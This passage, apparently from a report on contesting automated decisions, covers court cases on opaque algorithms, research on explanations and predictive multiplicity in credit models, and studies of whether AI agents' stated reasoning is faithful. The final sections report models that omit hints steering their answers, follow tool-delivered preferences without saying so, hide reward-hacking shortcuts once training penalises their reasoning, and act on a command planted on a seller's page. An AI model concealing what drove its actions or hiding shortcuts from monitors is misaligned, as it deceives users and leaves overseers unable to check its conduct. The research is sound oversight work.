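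The judge did not order SAS to reveal its method. He reasoned that if a public body bases such serious decisions on an algorithm too secret to allow due process, the court can strike down the policy without requiring disclosure of the trade secret. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on these scores as long as nobody could independently test them.

The teachers also argued that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be used at all. The judge rejected this claim because the Constitution requires only a rational connection between a policy and its aim, and allows governments to use imprecise measures. The judge did let them go to trial on their objection that they could not check the system for errors.

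In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a six-year prison sentence. The judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated Eric Loomis as likely to reoffend. The company that made it would not disclose how it weighted its factors. The court held that Loomis could check the answers he had given and the public records the tool used, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court also required future reports containing such scores to carry written warnings, including one that the weighting is secret.

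In Houston, a score could be enough to end a teacher's career, while in Wisconsin it was supposed to be one factor among several. Loomis could also see more of his own data than the teachers could, but checking his answers would reveal only a wrong input. He was no more able than the teachers to find an error in the calculation. The Wisconsin court could have protected the company's secret by telling judges not to use the score, much as the Houston judge suggested a year later, but it instead warned them about a problem that the defendant could not investigate.

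In their American analysis of Ms Tramp's case, Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman cite *Loomis* and predict that she would probably learn nothing about an algorithm that a private company had built. They think her chances would be better if the government had built it. *Houston* suggests that people can make progress in challenging a private company's algorithm without getting the code, as the teachers did in that case. Neither ruling is binding nationwide.

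### An airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the customer had a screenshot of what the airline's chatbot had told him, so secrecy was not the problem. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website said the reduction did not apply to travel already completed, and Air Canada refused to pay.

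Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot, and found that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

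The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but Colorado's legislature has since adopted a similar principle for the decisions its act covers. Using an automated system does not excuse an organisation from any duty or liability it has under other laws. If a decision is discriminatory, the courts must divide the fault between operator and provider according to what each did, and generally neither can use a contract to pass its share to the other.

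A provider may also have to answer directly to the affected person. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued Workday, which supplied employers with screening software. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let his discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers, because the employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to its software. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated.

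The customer with the expensive printer could use the reasoning in *Moffatt* if the company that supplied her shopping agent tried to blame the agent. That reasoning would help her less if the company blamed the seller's web page. Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so the customer would have to show that the company had been careless in letting its agent act on whatever it read.

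## What evidence shows that an automated decision should be reversed?

Jake Moffatt could show the tribunal that Air Canada's refusal contradicted its chatbot's promise. An applicant rejected by a credit model rarely has such direct evidence. Even if the bank explains how the model calculated her score, she still has to show that the decision was wrong.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König conclude that the usual explanations of AI decisions do not show that a decision should be reversed. They think an applicant has a stronger case if she can show that equally good models give different results for her, that her file contains a wrong entry, or that the model left out relevant facts. They judge every decision by the operator's own aims, reasoning that most disputes never reach a court and that an operator that takes its own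 principles seriously should concede when someone shows it has departed from them.

### What the bank decided and what it should have decided

Elena, an invented applicant, asks her bank for a loan. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it cannot know in advance who will. It therefore uses a model to estimate each applicant's probability of repaying, and lends if the estimate is above 0.50. (A real bank would probably set a higher threshold, but 0.50 keeps the arithmetic simple.) Elena's estimate is 0.48, so the bank refuses her.

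Freiesleben and colleagues compare the decision a bank made with two decisions it should have made. In their formulas, 1 means approve and 0 means refuse. The normatively correct decision is

d*(i) = y(i)

where i is the applicant and y is 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not. The bank should lend to Elena if she would in fact repay. "Normatively" refers only to the bank's own aim, whether or not the aim is a good one.

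The epistemically correct decision is

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0

where x stands for her true features, such as her income, p(x) is the real probability that someone with those features repays, and τ is the threshold. This is the best decision the bank could make from the features it has chosen to look at. It can still turn out badly, because a borrower with excellent prospects may lose her job. By choosing a threshold, the bank chooses how much of this risk to accept.

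The actual decision is

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

where p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability and x̃ is what the bank has on file. The estimate may differ from the real probability, and the file may differ from the truth. For Elena, p̂(x̃) is 0.48.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from d*(i), and epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x). If Elena would have repaid, her refusal is normatively contestable, but she can almost never prove she would have repaid a loan she didn't get. If 55% of people with her true features repay, her refusal is also epistemically contestable, and evidence about her file or the model might show that it is.

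### How counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors work

Many explanation methods treat the model as a sealed box. They feed it different inputs, observe the outputs and describe the pattern.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions, partly to help people contest them. A program starts with the applicant's data and searches for a small change that would flip the decision. For Elena, it might find that she would have got the loan if her income had been €80 a month higher. Ideally the program returns the smallest such change, but most programs search by trial and error and return a small change that may not be the smallest.

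LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It generates many variations on Elena's data, collects the model's score for each one, and fits a simple weighted sum to the scores:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wᵣxᵣ

Each weight w estimates how much a feature raises or lowers the score of people similar to Elena. For example, a negative weight on existing debt means that more debt lowers the score. The sum approximates the model only for people like her. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that the weights are also uncertain, partly because they depend on which variations the program happens to generate.

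The same three researchers later developed Anchors, which looks for a rule sufficient to determine the decision, such as "if income is below €2,000 and the term is more than 31 months, refuse". A rule's precision is the share of cases that get the same decision as the applicant's, among nearby variations that satisfy the rule. At 95% precision, the model would refuse 95 out of 100 such variations.

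### Why a strange explanation doesn't prove a wrong decision

An explanation can reveal that a model contradicts common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, on a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. The tree rejected an applicant who requested a loan of 1,344, but a counterfactual showed that it would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, so the tree appeared to treat a larger request as a sign of lower risk.

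If, as common sense suggests, borrowing more doesn't make anyone more likely to repay, then the tree was wrong about at least one of the two amounts. But the error may have been approving 1,382 rather than refusing 1,344, in which case the applicant still has no claim to the loan. The tree was also a poor model. It classified 68% of the test applicants correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct about 70% of the time.

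Freiesleben and colleagues prove a result of this kind for each method, assuming that the person's intuition is correct. For example, a counterfactual can conflict with the intuition that near-identical people should get the same decision. If it does, the model decides wrongly about either the applicant or someone very similar to her.

A LIME explanation can conflict with the intuition that a feature should only help or only hurt. Such a conflict is even weaker evidence that a decision should be reversed, and it is evidence only if LIME's weighted sum fits the model closely enough. In one of the paper's constructed examples, the true probability rises from 0.55 to 0.65 as a feature increases, while the model's estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.70. The model has the relationship backwards, but with a threshold of 0.50 it approves everyone it should.

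| Level | Meaning for a refused applicant | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Overruling evidence comes closest |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true features justify a loan | A corrected file; predictive multiplicity, as a matter of probability |
| "Somewhere contestability" | The model decides wrongly about someone very similar | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
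| "Somewhere inaccuracy" | The model's estimate is off for someone very similar | A LIME weight that conflicts with a correct intuition |

The two lower levels carry little weight, since most models make errors somewhere.

The case is even stronger for counterfactuals than the researchers make it, because any threshold separates people who are almost identical. A bank with a perfect model and a cutoff of 0.5 would still refuse someone at 0.499 and approve someone at 0.501, and both decisions would be correct by the bank's own standards. So the fact that Elena would have got her loan with €80 more doesn't necessarily mean the bank misjudged her or anyone else.

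The case against Anchors has a gap. Suppose anyone with large savings should get a loan. If Elena has large savings and the bank refuses her, its decision about her is wrong. The paper's counterexample uses a rule that doesn't cover the person in question. Even so, the Anchor helps Elena very little, because it is the savings rule that shows the decision is wrong, and she would have to prove that rule some other way.

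Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions about other applicants that the bank's model could still have produced, given that it scored Elena at 0.48. They proved that ordinary counterfactuals, even a large collection of them, fail this test if the model can be a decision tree of any depth, and so do Anchors with a precision below 100%.

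The explanations become informative if Elena also knows that the model is simple, for example that the decision tree has at most five questions. A guarantee that no smaller change would have flipped the decision also helps, because then every applicant who differs from her by less than that change gets the same decision. A bank could improve its explanations by adding such facts. The proofs concern what she can know for certain, and Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding bugs.

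### Letting people choose the questions

Huang and Grote set a lower standard for explanations. They count a decision as contestable once a person has enough evidence to start a review, even if it is not enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, some counterfactuals are very good evidence. In one of their examples, an employer rejects Kenji, who would have got the job either with one more year of experience or if he were white. Experience may be the smaller change by the program's measure, but Huang and Grote think he should still be able to rely on the counterfactual about race.

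This evidence is hard to get because many counterfactuals are true of any decision, and the employer chooses which to send. The employer can pick the harmless ones, a practice that Huang and Grote, following Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, call explanation hacking.

Even an honest employer could miss discrimination that shows up only when two features change together. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. The number of tests needed to cover every combination grows quickly. With two options for each feature, three suspect features require 7 tests and ten require 1,023.

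Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find the other failures that Huang and Grote consider. A counterfactual would reveal the error in Aisha's mortgage file only by luck, and Yaojun could use one only if he knew how diet, iron and his blood disorder were connected.

Huang and Grote would let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. Kenji could then ask about race even if the employer didn't want him to. The number is limited because someone with unlimited questions might reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. But with a limit, people can waste their questions, so Huang and Grote want caseworkers to help them in the way a doctor helps patients, who often don't know which of their habits might explain a headache until the doctor asks.

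Stewart proposes a more detailed version. A person would have 30 days to ask for access and could then submit 50 altered inputs to the version of the model that made the decision. Fifty tests are enough to try every combination of five suspect features, which takes 31, but not of six, which takes 63. In Stewart's invented example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, she scores 0.71. The employer would have to justify the difference, though it would not have to hire her.

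This is consistent with Günther and colleagues' finding that a few answers reveal little about how a complex model treats everyone else, because Maria only needs to know how the model treats one altered version of herself.

An operator can cheat even when people run their own tests. Günther and colleagues cite studies from 2020 to 2026 which found that a dishonest provider can manipulate many explanation methods, and that outsiders have trouble detecting it afterwards. An operator could recognise the artificial inputs that LIME generates and give them innocuous scores, while scoring real applicants by another rule. It could do the same to Maria's altered applications. Stewart compares this to carmakers cheating in emissions tests, and proposes that regulators run unannounced tests and penalise operators that treat test inputs differently. Honest explanations also have limits, because the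 results of Günther and colleagues and of Freiesleben and colleagues hold even when the operator isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Stewart's survey of court cases also suggests that explanations matter less than evidence. In finished cases where challengers had some evidence about the system, they won 34 of 36 when they had received a detailed explanation and 33 of 35 when they had received none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. Four cases are too few to prove much, and the survey's selection problem applies here too.

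### Ten models that disagree about Elena

When a bank develops a model, it makes choices that its data don't determine. Some are arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, which is called predictive multiplicity. Researchers call the group of equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after the film in which people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

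Suppose that Elena's bank could just as well have used any of ten models, including its own. All ten are right about 80% of past borrowers. Six of them, including the bank's, score Elena at 0.50 or below, and four score her above. If she deserves the loan, six models are wrong about her. If she doesn't, four are. Whatever the truth, at least four of the ten get her wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues express this as a lower bound on the probability of an error:

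P(d̂(x) ≠ d(x)) ≥ min{P(d̂(x) = 1), P(d̂(x) = 0)}

These probabilities refer to a model drawn at random from those the bank might have ended up with. Elena's bound is 40%, the smaller of 40% and 60%.

This number measures how unreliable the bank's way of choosing a model is for someone like Elena, not the probability that her refusal was wrong. If she is in fact a bad risk, the four models that approve her are wrong, and the bank happened to pick a model that classified her correctly.

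The bound is also the same whether the bank's model sided with the majority or the minority. If nine models approved her and only the bank's refused, her case would seem excellent, but the bound would be 10%, the same as if nine had refused her and one had approved. She should therefore ask how many models approved her and how many refused. Because the smaller of two shares can never exceed one half, predictive multiplicity alone never establishes that a decision was probably wrong. It is therefore a good reason to review a decision but a weak reason to reverse it, although Freiesleben and colleagues list it among the evidence that can warrant a reversal.

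A bound of zero would not clear the bank either, because ten models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Small samples also tend to understate how much models disagree. If all the possible models split evenly on Elena's case, the true bound would be 50%, but a random sample of ten would give about 38% on average.

Somebody also has to decide which models count as equally good. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses the common definition, which admits every model of a given type whose error is close enough to that of a reference model f₀:

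R(ε) = {f : err(f) ≤ err(f₀) + ε}

Depending on how large it sets the tolerance ε, a bank might find anywhere from no rivals to its model to thousands. Freiesleben and colleagues instead require the models to come from the same selection process, so that they reflect the same background knowledge as well as fitting the data. They also want the bank to draw the models at random, without regard to the applicant's data, so that it can't look for ten models that happen to agree with it.

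### How common is disagreement, and who should benefit from it?

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that an applicant in Elena's position may have grounds to question whether the decision was fair and objective. But the bank can't decide what to do from the models' disagreement alone. Suppose the ten models give her scores of 0.41, 0.44, 0.46, 0.47, 0.48, 0.49, 0.52, 0.53, 0.55 and 0.58. The bank would refuse her if it used a majority vote or the average score, 0.493. If it picked a model at random, she would have a 40% chance of a loan. It would approve her if it used the most favourable model.

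Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tried several such policies on real data. Prisons in Catalonia have used the RisCanvi tool since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will return to prison within five years of release. Staff consider its ratings when advising on matters such as parole. The researchers built 78 alternative models with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

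Two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. The disagreements mostly concerned people close to the threshold, even though the models weighted the same features quite differently. By the same measure, two of Elena's ten models picked at random would agree about her only 47% of the time. Most applicants may therefore find that the alternative models agree with the decision, while those near the threshold have a real argument. However, the alternatives to RisCanvi were all simple scoring systems built under the same fairness constraints, and earlier studies of other datasets often found more disagreement.

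Singh and Castillo recommend giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They call this a "built-in appeal" because inmates get the result of a successful objection without having to object. The table compares this policy with single models of the same simple type, averaged over ten runs.

| Result on the 2019 releases | Single model | Lowest score from the pool |
|---|---|---|
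| Overall accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| People wrongly rated as likely to return | 43.0% of those who did not | 27.8% |
| People wrongly rated as unlikely to return | 17.0% of those who did | 31.1% |

The policy spares many people a mistaken high rating but misses more of those who do return. It still misses far fewer than the current version of RisCanvi, which missed 84.3%. Adding a model to the pool can lower a person's score but never raise it, so the policy's leniency depends partly on the number of models. An institution using the policy would have to fix that number in advance.

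Singh and Castillo defend the policy with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and they suggest it for other decisions that punish people. It would fit a decision to cut off a claimant's benefits for suspected fraud. Elena has a weaker claim to it, because a refused loan is not a punishment, and a bank that lent to anyone approved by at least one of ten models would have to cover the extra defaults.

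If a loan officer makes the final decision, Elena would also need to know how the officer used the score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that earlier research generally did not test whether disagreements between models affect the decisions people make. An officer who would have refused Elena at either 0.48 or 0.52 would have made the same decision with several of the other models.

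### A corrected income

Now suppose the bank's file lists Elena's income as €1,900 a month, but she earns €2,300 and has the payslips to prove it. The bank enters the correct figure and runs its model again.

| | With €1,900 (on file) | With €2,300 (true) |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's model | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| The other nine models | 0.41, 0.44, 0.46, 0.47, 0.49, 0.52, 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 | 0.47, 0.50, 0.52, 0.53, 0.55, 0.58, 0.59, 0.61, 0.64 |
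| Models that approve her | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Lower bound on the error | 40%, but not valid with a wrong income | 20% |

With her file corrected, the bank's model now approves Elena. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if the model is correct, a decision is epistemically contestable when the correct data would reverse it. The bank can hardly question a model it has just used to refuse her, so a corrected file is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence. Elena needs only a payslip and a second run of the model, and doesn't have to explain why the model works as it does.

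Her two arguments do not fit together well, because citing the ten models means saying that the bank's model is no more likely to be right than the others, while relying on her payslips means treating its answer as the right one. The bank could also use the first argument against her by pointing out that two of the ten models still produce a refusal. She would do better to rely on the payslips and mention the other models only if the correction fails to change the result.

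Correcting the applicant's income might well leave the decision unchanged. If she really earned €1,950, her score might rise only to 0.487, which is too low for approval. The bank would still have to correct its file, but the error would give her no claim to the loan. Unless the model is run again with the correct income, neither she nor a regulator can tell whether the error changed the decision.

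### Facts that the model never considered

Finally, suppose the file and the model are both right. Of every 100 people with Elena's features, 48 repay, so the bank was correct to refuse her by its own standards. But she has five years of statements showing she always paid her rent on time, and the model doesn't use rent data. Suppose 25 of the 100 have a record like hers, and 18 of those 25 repay. With that record, her probability of repaying is 72%, well above the threshold.

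Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence. The refusal was right given what the bank looked at, and wrong given everything it could have known. They rely on a principle from philosophy that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence, and they support it with a proof about errors:

E[d* ≠ d(X,E)] ≤ E[d* ≠ d(X)]

Here X stands for the features in the model, and the E inside the brackets stands for the extra evidence. A bank that uses the extra evidence perfectly should expect to make no more mistakes than before. In Elena's group, refusing all 100 people wrongly turns away the 48 who would have repaid. If the bank lends to the 25 with good rent records, it makes 7 bad loans and wrongly turns away 30 people, or 37 mistakes in total.

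The proof works for a threshold of 0.50, but not for every threshold. Suppose a bank lends only to people whose probability of repaying is above 0.80, because a default costs it four times as much as turning away a good customer. In a group of 100 where 85 would repay, it lends to everyone and makes 15 mistakes. New evidence then picks out 40 of them, of whom only 30 would repay. If the bank refuses all 40, it turns away 30 good customers and still makes 5 bad loans among the other 60. Its mistakes rise from 15 to 35, but its costs fall from 60 to 50, counting each lost good customer as 1. The bank therefore still has a financial reason to consider the evidence, even though 30 good customers lose their loans. The same principle that helps Elena would also justify a bank in asking everybody for more data.

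In practice, neither the bank nor Elena can calculate the 72% figure. The bank never recorded rent, so it has no past borrowers to compare her with, and she has no data on other borrowers. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise that the roles are now reversed, because Elena has to explain to the bank why her evidence should change its estimate. They expect the two sides to negotiate. The bank will bear in mind that people send only the evidence that helps them, and an applicant who argues well may do better than one with a better record. The researchers think operators should be most willing to listen when a model performs poorly or its prediction about the person is uncertain. Elena's prediction is uncertain because her score of 0.48 is close to the threshold of 0.50.

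### Who has to produce the evidence?

Elena can get her payslips and rent records herself, but only the bank or the model's provider can train nine rival models. That would be expensive, since each model would have to be as accurate and fair as the original is required to be. The second run with her true income costs little, but the bank has to do it or let her do it. Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR as arguably giving her a right to all this already. That reading goes further than the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

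Huang and Grote place the burden on the person, which is reasonable for facts about her own life but makes little sense for predictive multiplicity, because a bank that never trains a second model has no disagreement between models to disclose. Singh and Castillo's policy removes that burden by settling doubtful cases in her favour before she objects. Stewart would shift the burden to operators when evidence is missing. They would have to keep logs for three years, and if they could no longer produce the relevant records, a reviewer would count that against them.

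These proposals suit a bank that wants to avoid refusing good customers. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the two sides want the same thing, but acknowledge that this is often untrue. A welfare office with a savings target has little reason to look for models that would have led it to pay the claimant. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides want different things.

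### Objections that this evidence cannot support

Freiesleben and colleagues hold an operator to its own aims, so the evidence they describe cannot support an objection to those aims or to the threshold. They deliberately leave ethical objections to research on fairness. In the health-care case, for example, ten equally accurate versions of the algorithm would all have predicted cost, so they might all have ranked a sick patient too low. Proof that she was sicker than her score suggested would have counted as overruling evidence only if it also showed that her care would be expensive.

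The man whom Svea Ekonomi refused a loan would have had similar trouble. The lender was right that he was a Finnish-speaking man from the countryside, and other models trained on the same groups might well have refused him too. Proof of a good income might have got him the loan, but only as an exception.

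## Do an AI agent's stated reasons show what caused its action?

Elena's bank needed a separate program to explain its credit model, but an AI agent built on a language model can give its reasons in words. If the customer with the expensive printer asks her shopping agent why it chose that printer, it may reply that the printer had the best reviews for reliability. The printer may well have had the best reviews, but the agent may still have bought it because the operator's prompt favoured certain shops.

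Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasons match the process that produced the output. An unfaithful account can be accurate about the world and involve no intent to deceive, so a reader can rarely spot one from the text alone.

### Three accounts of one purchase

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. A provider that hides this text may release a summary instead. The customer can also ask the agent for its reasons after the purchase.

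When an AI agent is asked to explain a past action, it writes a new account. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, note that a model typically has no access to its earlier reasoning once it has answered, so they had to paste that reasoning back into the conversation to question models about it. An agent asked about a purchase it made last week may therefore have to infer its reasons from the record of what it did, much as the customer would.

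Providers also limit what outsiders can read. In tests by Henselmans and colleagues, GPT-5.4 returned its reasoning only in encrypted form, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned only summaries. The researchers scored the summaries but cite work by Panfilov and colleagues showing that such summaries can misrepresent the reasoning. A cause can therefore be lost when the model writes its reasoning or when the provider summarizes it.

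The same study compared models' reasoning before a verdict with their final justifications on 200 moral dilemmas. Another model classified the main type of argument in each text, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule. For every model where this comparison was possible, the main type differed between the two texts on at least 20% of the dilemmas. This doesn't prove that either text was unfaithful, since a decision can have two good reasons and the classifier recorded only the most prominent one. But a person who challenged the final justification would often have missed the main argument in the earlier reasoning.

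### Planting a hint

Researchers cannot look up the true cause of a model's answer, so they introduce one. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the hint.

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as a supposed expert's opinion swayed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the model was probably not relying on that reasoning. The results varied greatly from task to task, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which recounts both studies.

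In 2025 Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a detailed explanation was not evidence of an honest one. When the models were rewarded in training for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

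Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed an answer 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged this in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure for it. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may account for the difference.

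The scoring method matters too. One method passed any reasoning that contained telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", and sent the rest to a panel of three models. The other used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
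| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone had stolen the answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Nearly all the reasoning counted as disclosing the professor's opinion under the first method, but barely half counted as admitting reliance on it under the second. Reasoning could pass the first test and fail the second if the model noted the professor's view, wrote that it would work the problem out independently, and then gave the professor's answer. Someone who objects to a decision needs to be told what the decision relied on, which only the second method checks.

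The final answer is also unlikely to mention the hint. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so some of them may have explained very little.

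These rates give a rough idea of how much the customer can infer when the agent doesn't mention the preferred-shops instruction. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the instruction did or did not decide her purchase, and that the agent never mentions it unless it mattered. If the agent's reasoning discloses such influences 70% of the time, finding no mention there lowers the probability that the instruction decided the purchase from 50% to 23%. If she has only the final account, with a disclosure rate of 29%, finding no mention lowers the probability to 42%, so she has learned almost nothing. Both estimates also assume that an agent discloses influences as often when shopping as a model does when answering a quiz.

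### Causes that arrive through a tool

An AI agent may be less forthcoming about what influenced it when the information came through a tool. Agents collect much of their information this way, from emails, web pages and stored notes. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the route matters. They gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's own leanings. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. The evidence was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

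Among answers that took the user's side, the researchers counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. On every model, this happened less often when evidence of the user's preference came through a tool rather than a message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points on GLM 5.2 to 77 on OLMo 3.1-32B.

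Gema and colleagues also calculated how often a model followed the preference without saying so:

U = F × (1 − V)

F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision. U is the share of all answers that follow the preference without stating the decision in their reasoning. An agent that follows the preference in 60% of cases and says so in 40% of those has a U of 36%. U was higher for tool results on all 15 models, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

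Some of this may be coincidence. An answer can match the user's leanings even if the model ignored them, in which case the reasoning has no tailoring to report. A model that paid less attention to emails than to messages could therefore score as more secretive than it was. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the evidence, but could not remove it.

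The researchers also tried a system prompt that told the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and state how it had shaped the answer. The gap between messages and tools narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about the user's message. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. An operator therefore cannot count on a prompt instruction to make its agent's stated reasoning complete.

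In the printer example, the old price and the command on the seller's page would both have reached the agent through a tool. The experiment tested political and ethical preferences, so it does not show how often an agent's reasoning omits an old price. But its results suggest that the customer can't conclude the seller's page had no effect just because the agent's reasoning doesn't mention it.

### What happens when training rewards a clean account

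An operator embarrassed by its agent's reasoning might train the agent to write reasoning that looks better. In a small Google training run, separate from any production model, training accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end.

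According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while the related vocabulary in its reasoning fell by 61%. In a comparable run, after Google had hidden the reasoning from the training signal, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This suggests that training pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. If the shortcuts themselves rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, including 11 that the reasoning didn't mention, there were 126 at the end, including 46 that it didn't mention. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought it was improving.

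The same could happen to the shopping agent if its operator trained it on customers' ratings of its explanations. Customers would rate "it had the best reviews" above "my instructions favour this shop", so the agent would learn to give the first reason whether or not it was the real one. A regulator could create a similar incentive by fining operators only when an agent's reasoning contained an admission. It would do better to penalise the biased purchase, whatever the reasoning contained. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the training run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

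One small run can't establish how often this happens. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes the earlier experiments as inconsistent, with some finding damage and others not. OpenAI has disclosed that the models grading the work could read the reasoning in some training runs for its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which includes evidence that the reasoning remained useful for monitoring. The results may differ from Google's partly because a grader that can read the reasoning doesn't necessarily penalize it.

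Outsiders have trouble telling whether training has shaped a model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident. It also praises OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. A court that wants to rely on an agent's reasoning would have to ask the provider how it trained the model.

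Reasoning is probably most informative about what caused an action when the task is too hard for the model to do without it. *AI safety at the frontier* describes research at Google DeepMind that separates reasoning a model needs to reach a result from reasoning that only rationalises the result. A model would need the first kind to plan a complicated sabotage, but not to choose the wrong printer or to make most of the other decisions that people are likely to dispute.

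The range of tasks that models can do without written reasoning is also growing. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do much more without it than its predecessor could, and has much more control over what it writes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the company's ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning is "progressively diminishing".

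### Checking the account against the model's internals

Researchers can record a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and have built tools that describe them in words. In principle, such a tool could show that the agent was processing "preferred shop" while it wrote about reviews.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three of these tools help anyone identify causes. The researchers first collected examples of odd behaviour from ordinary use. In one, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program in which the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts, which showed that the misleading names had caused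 it.

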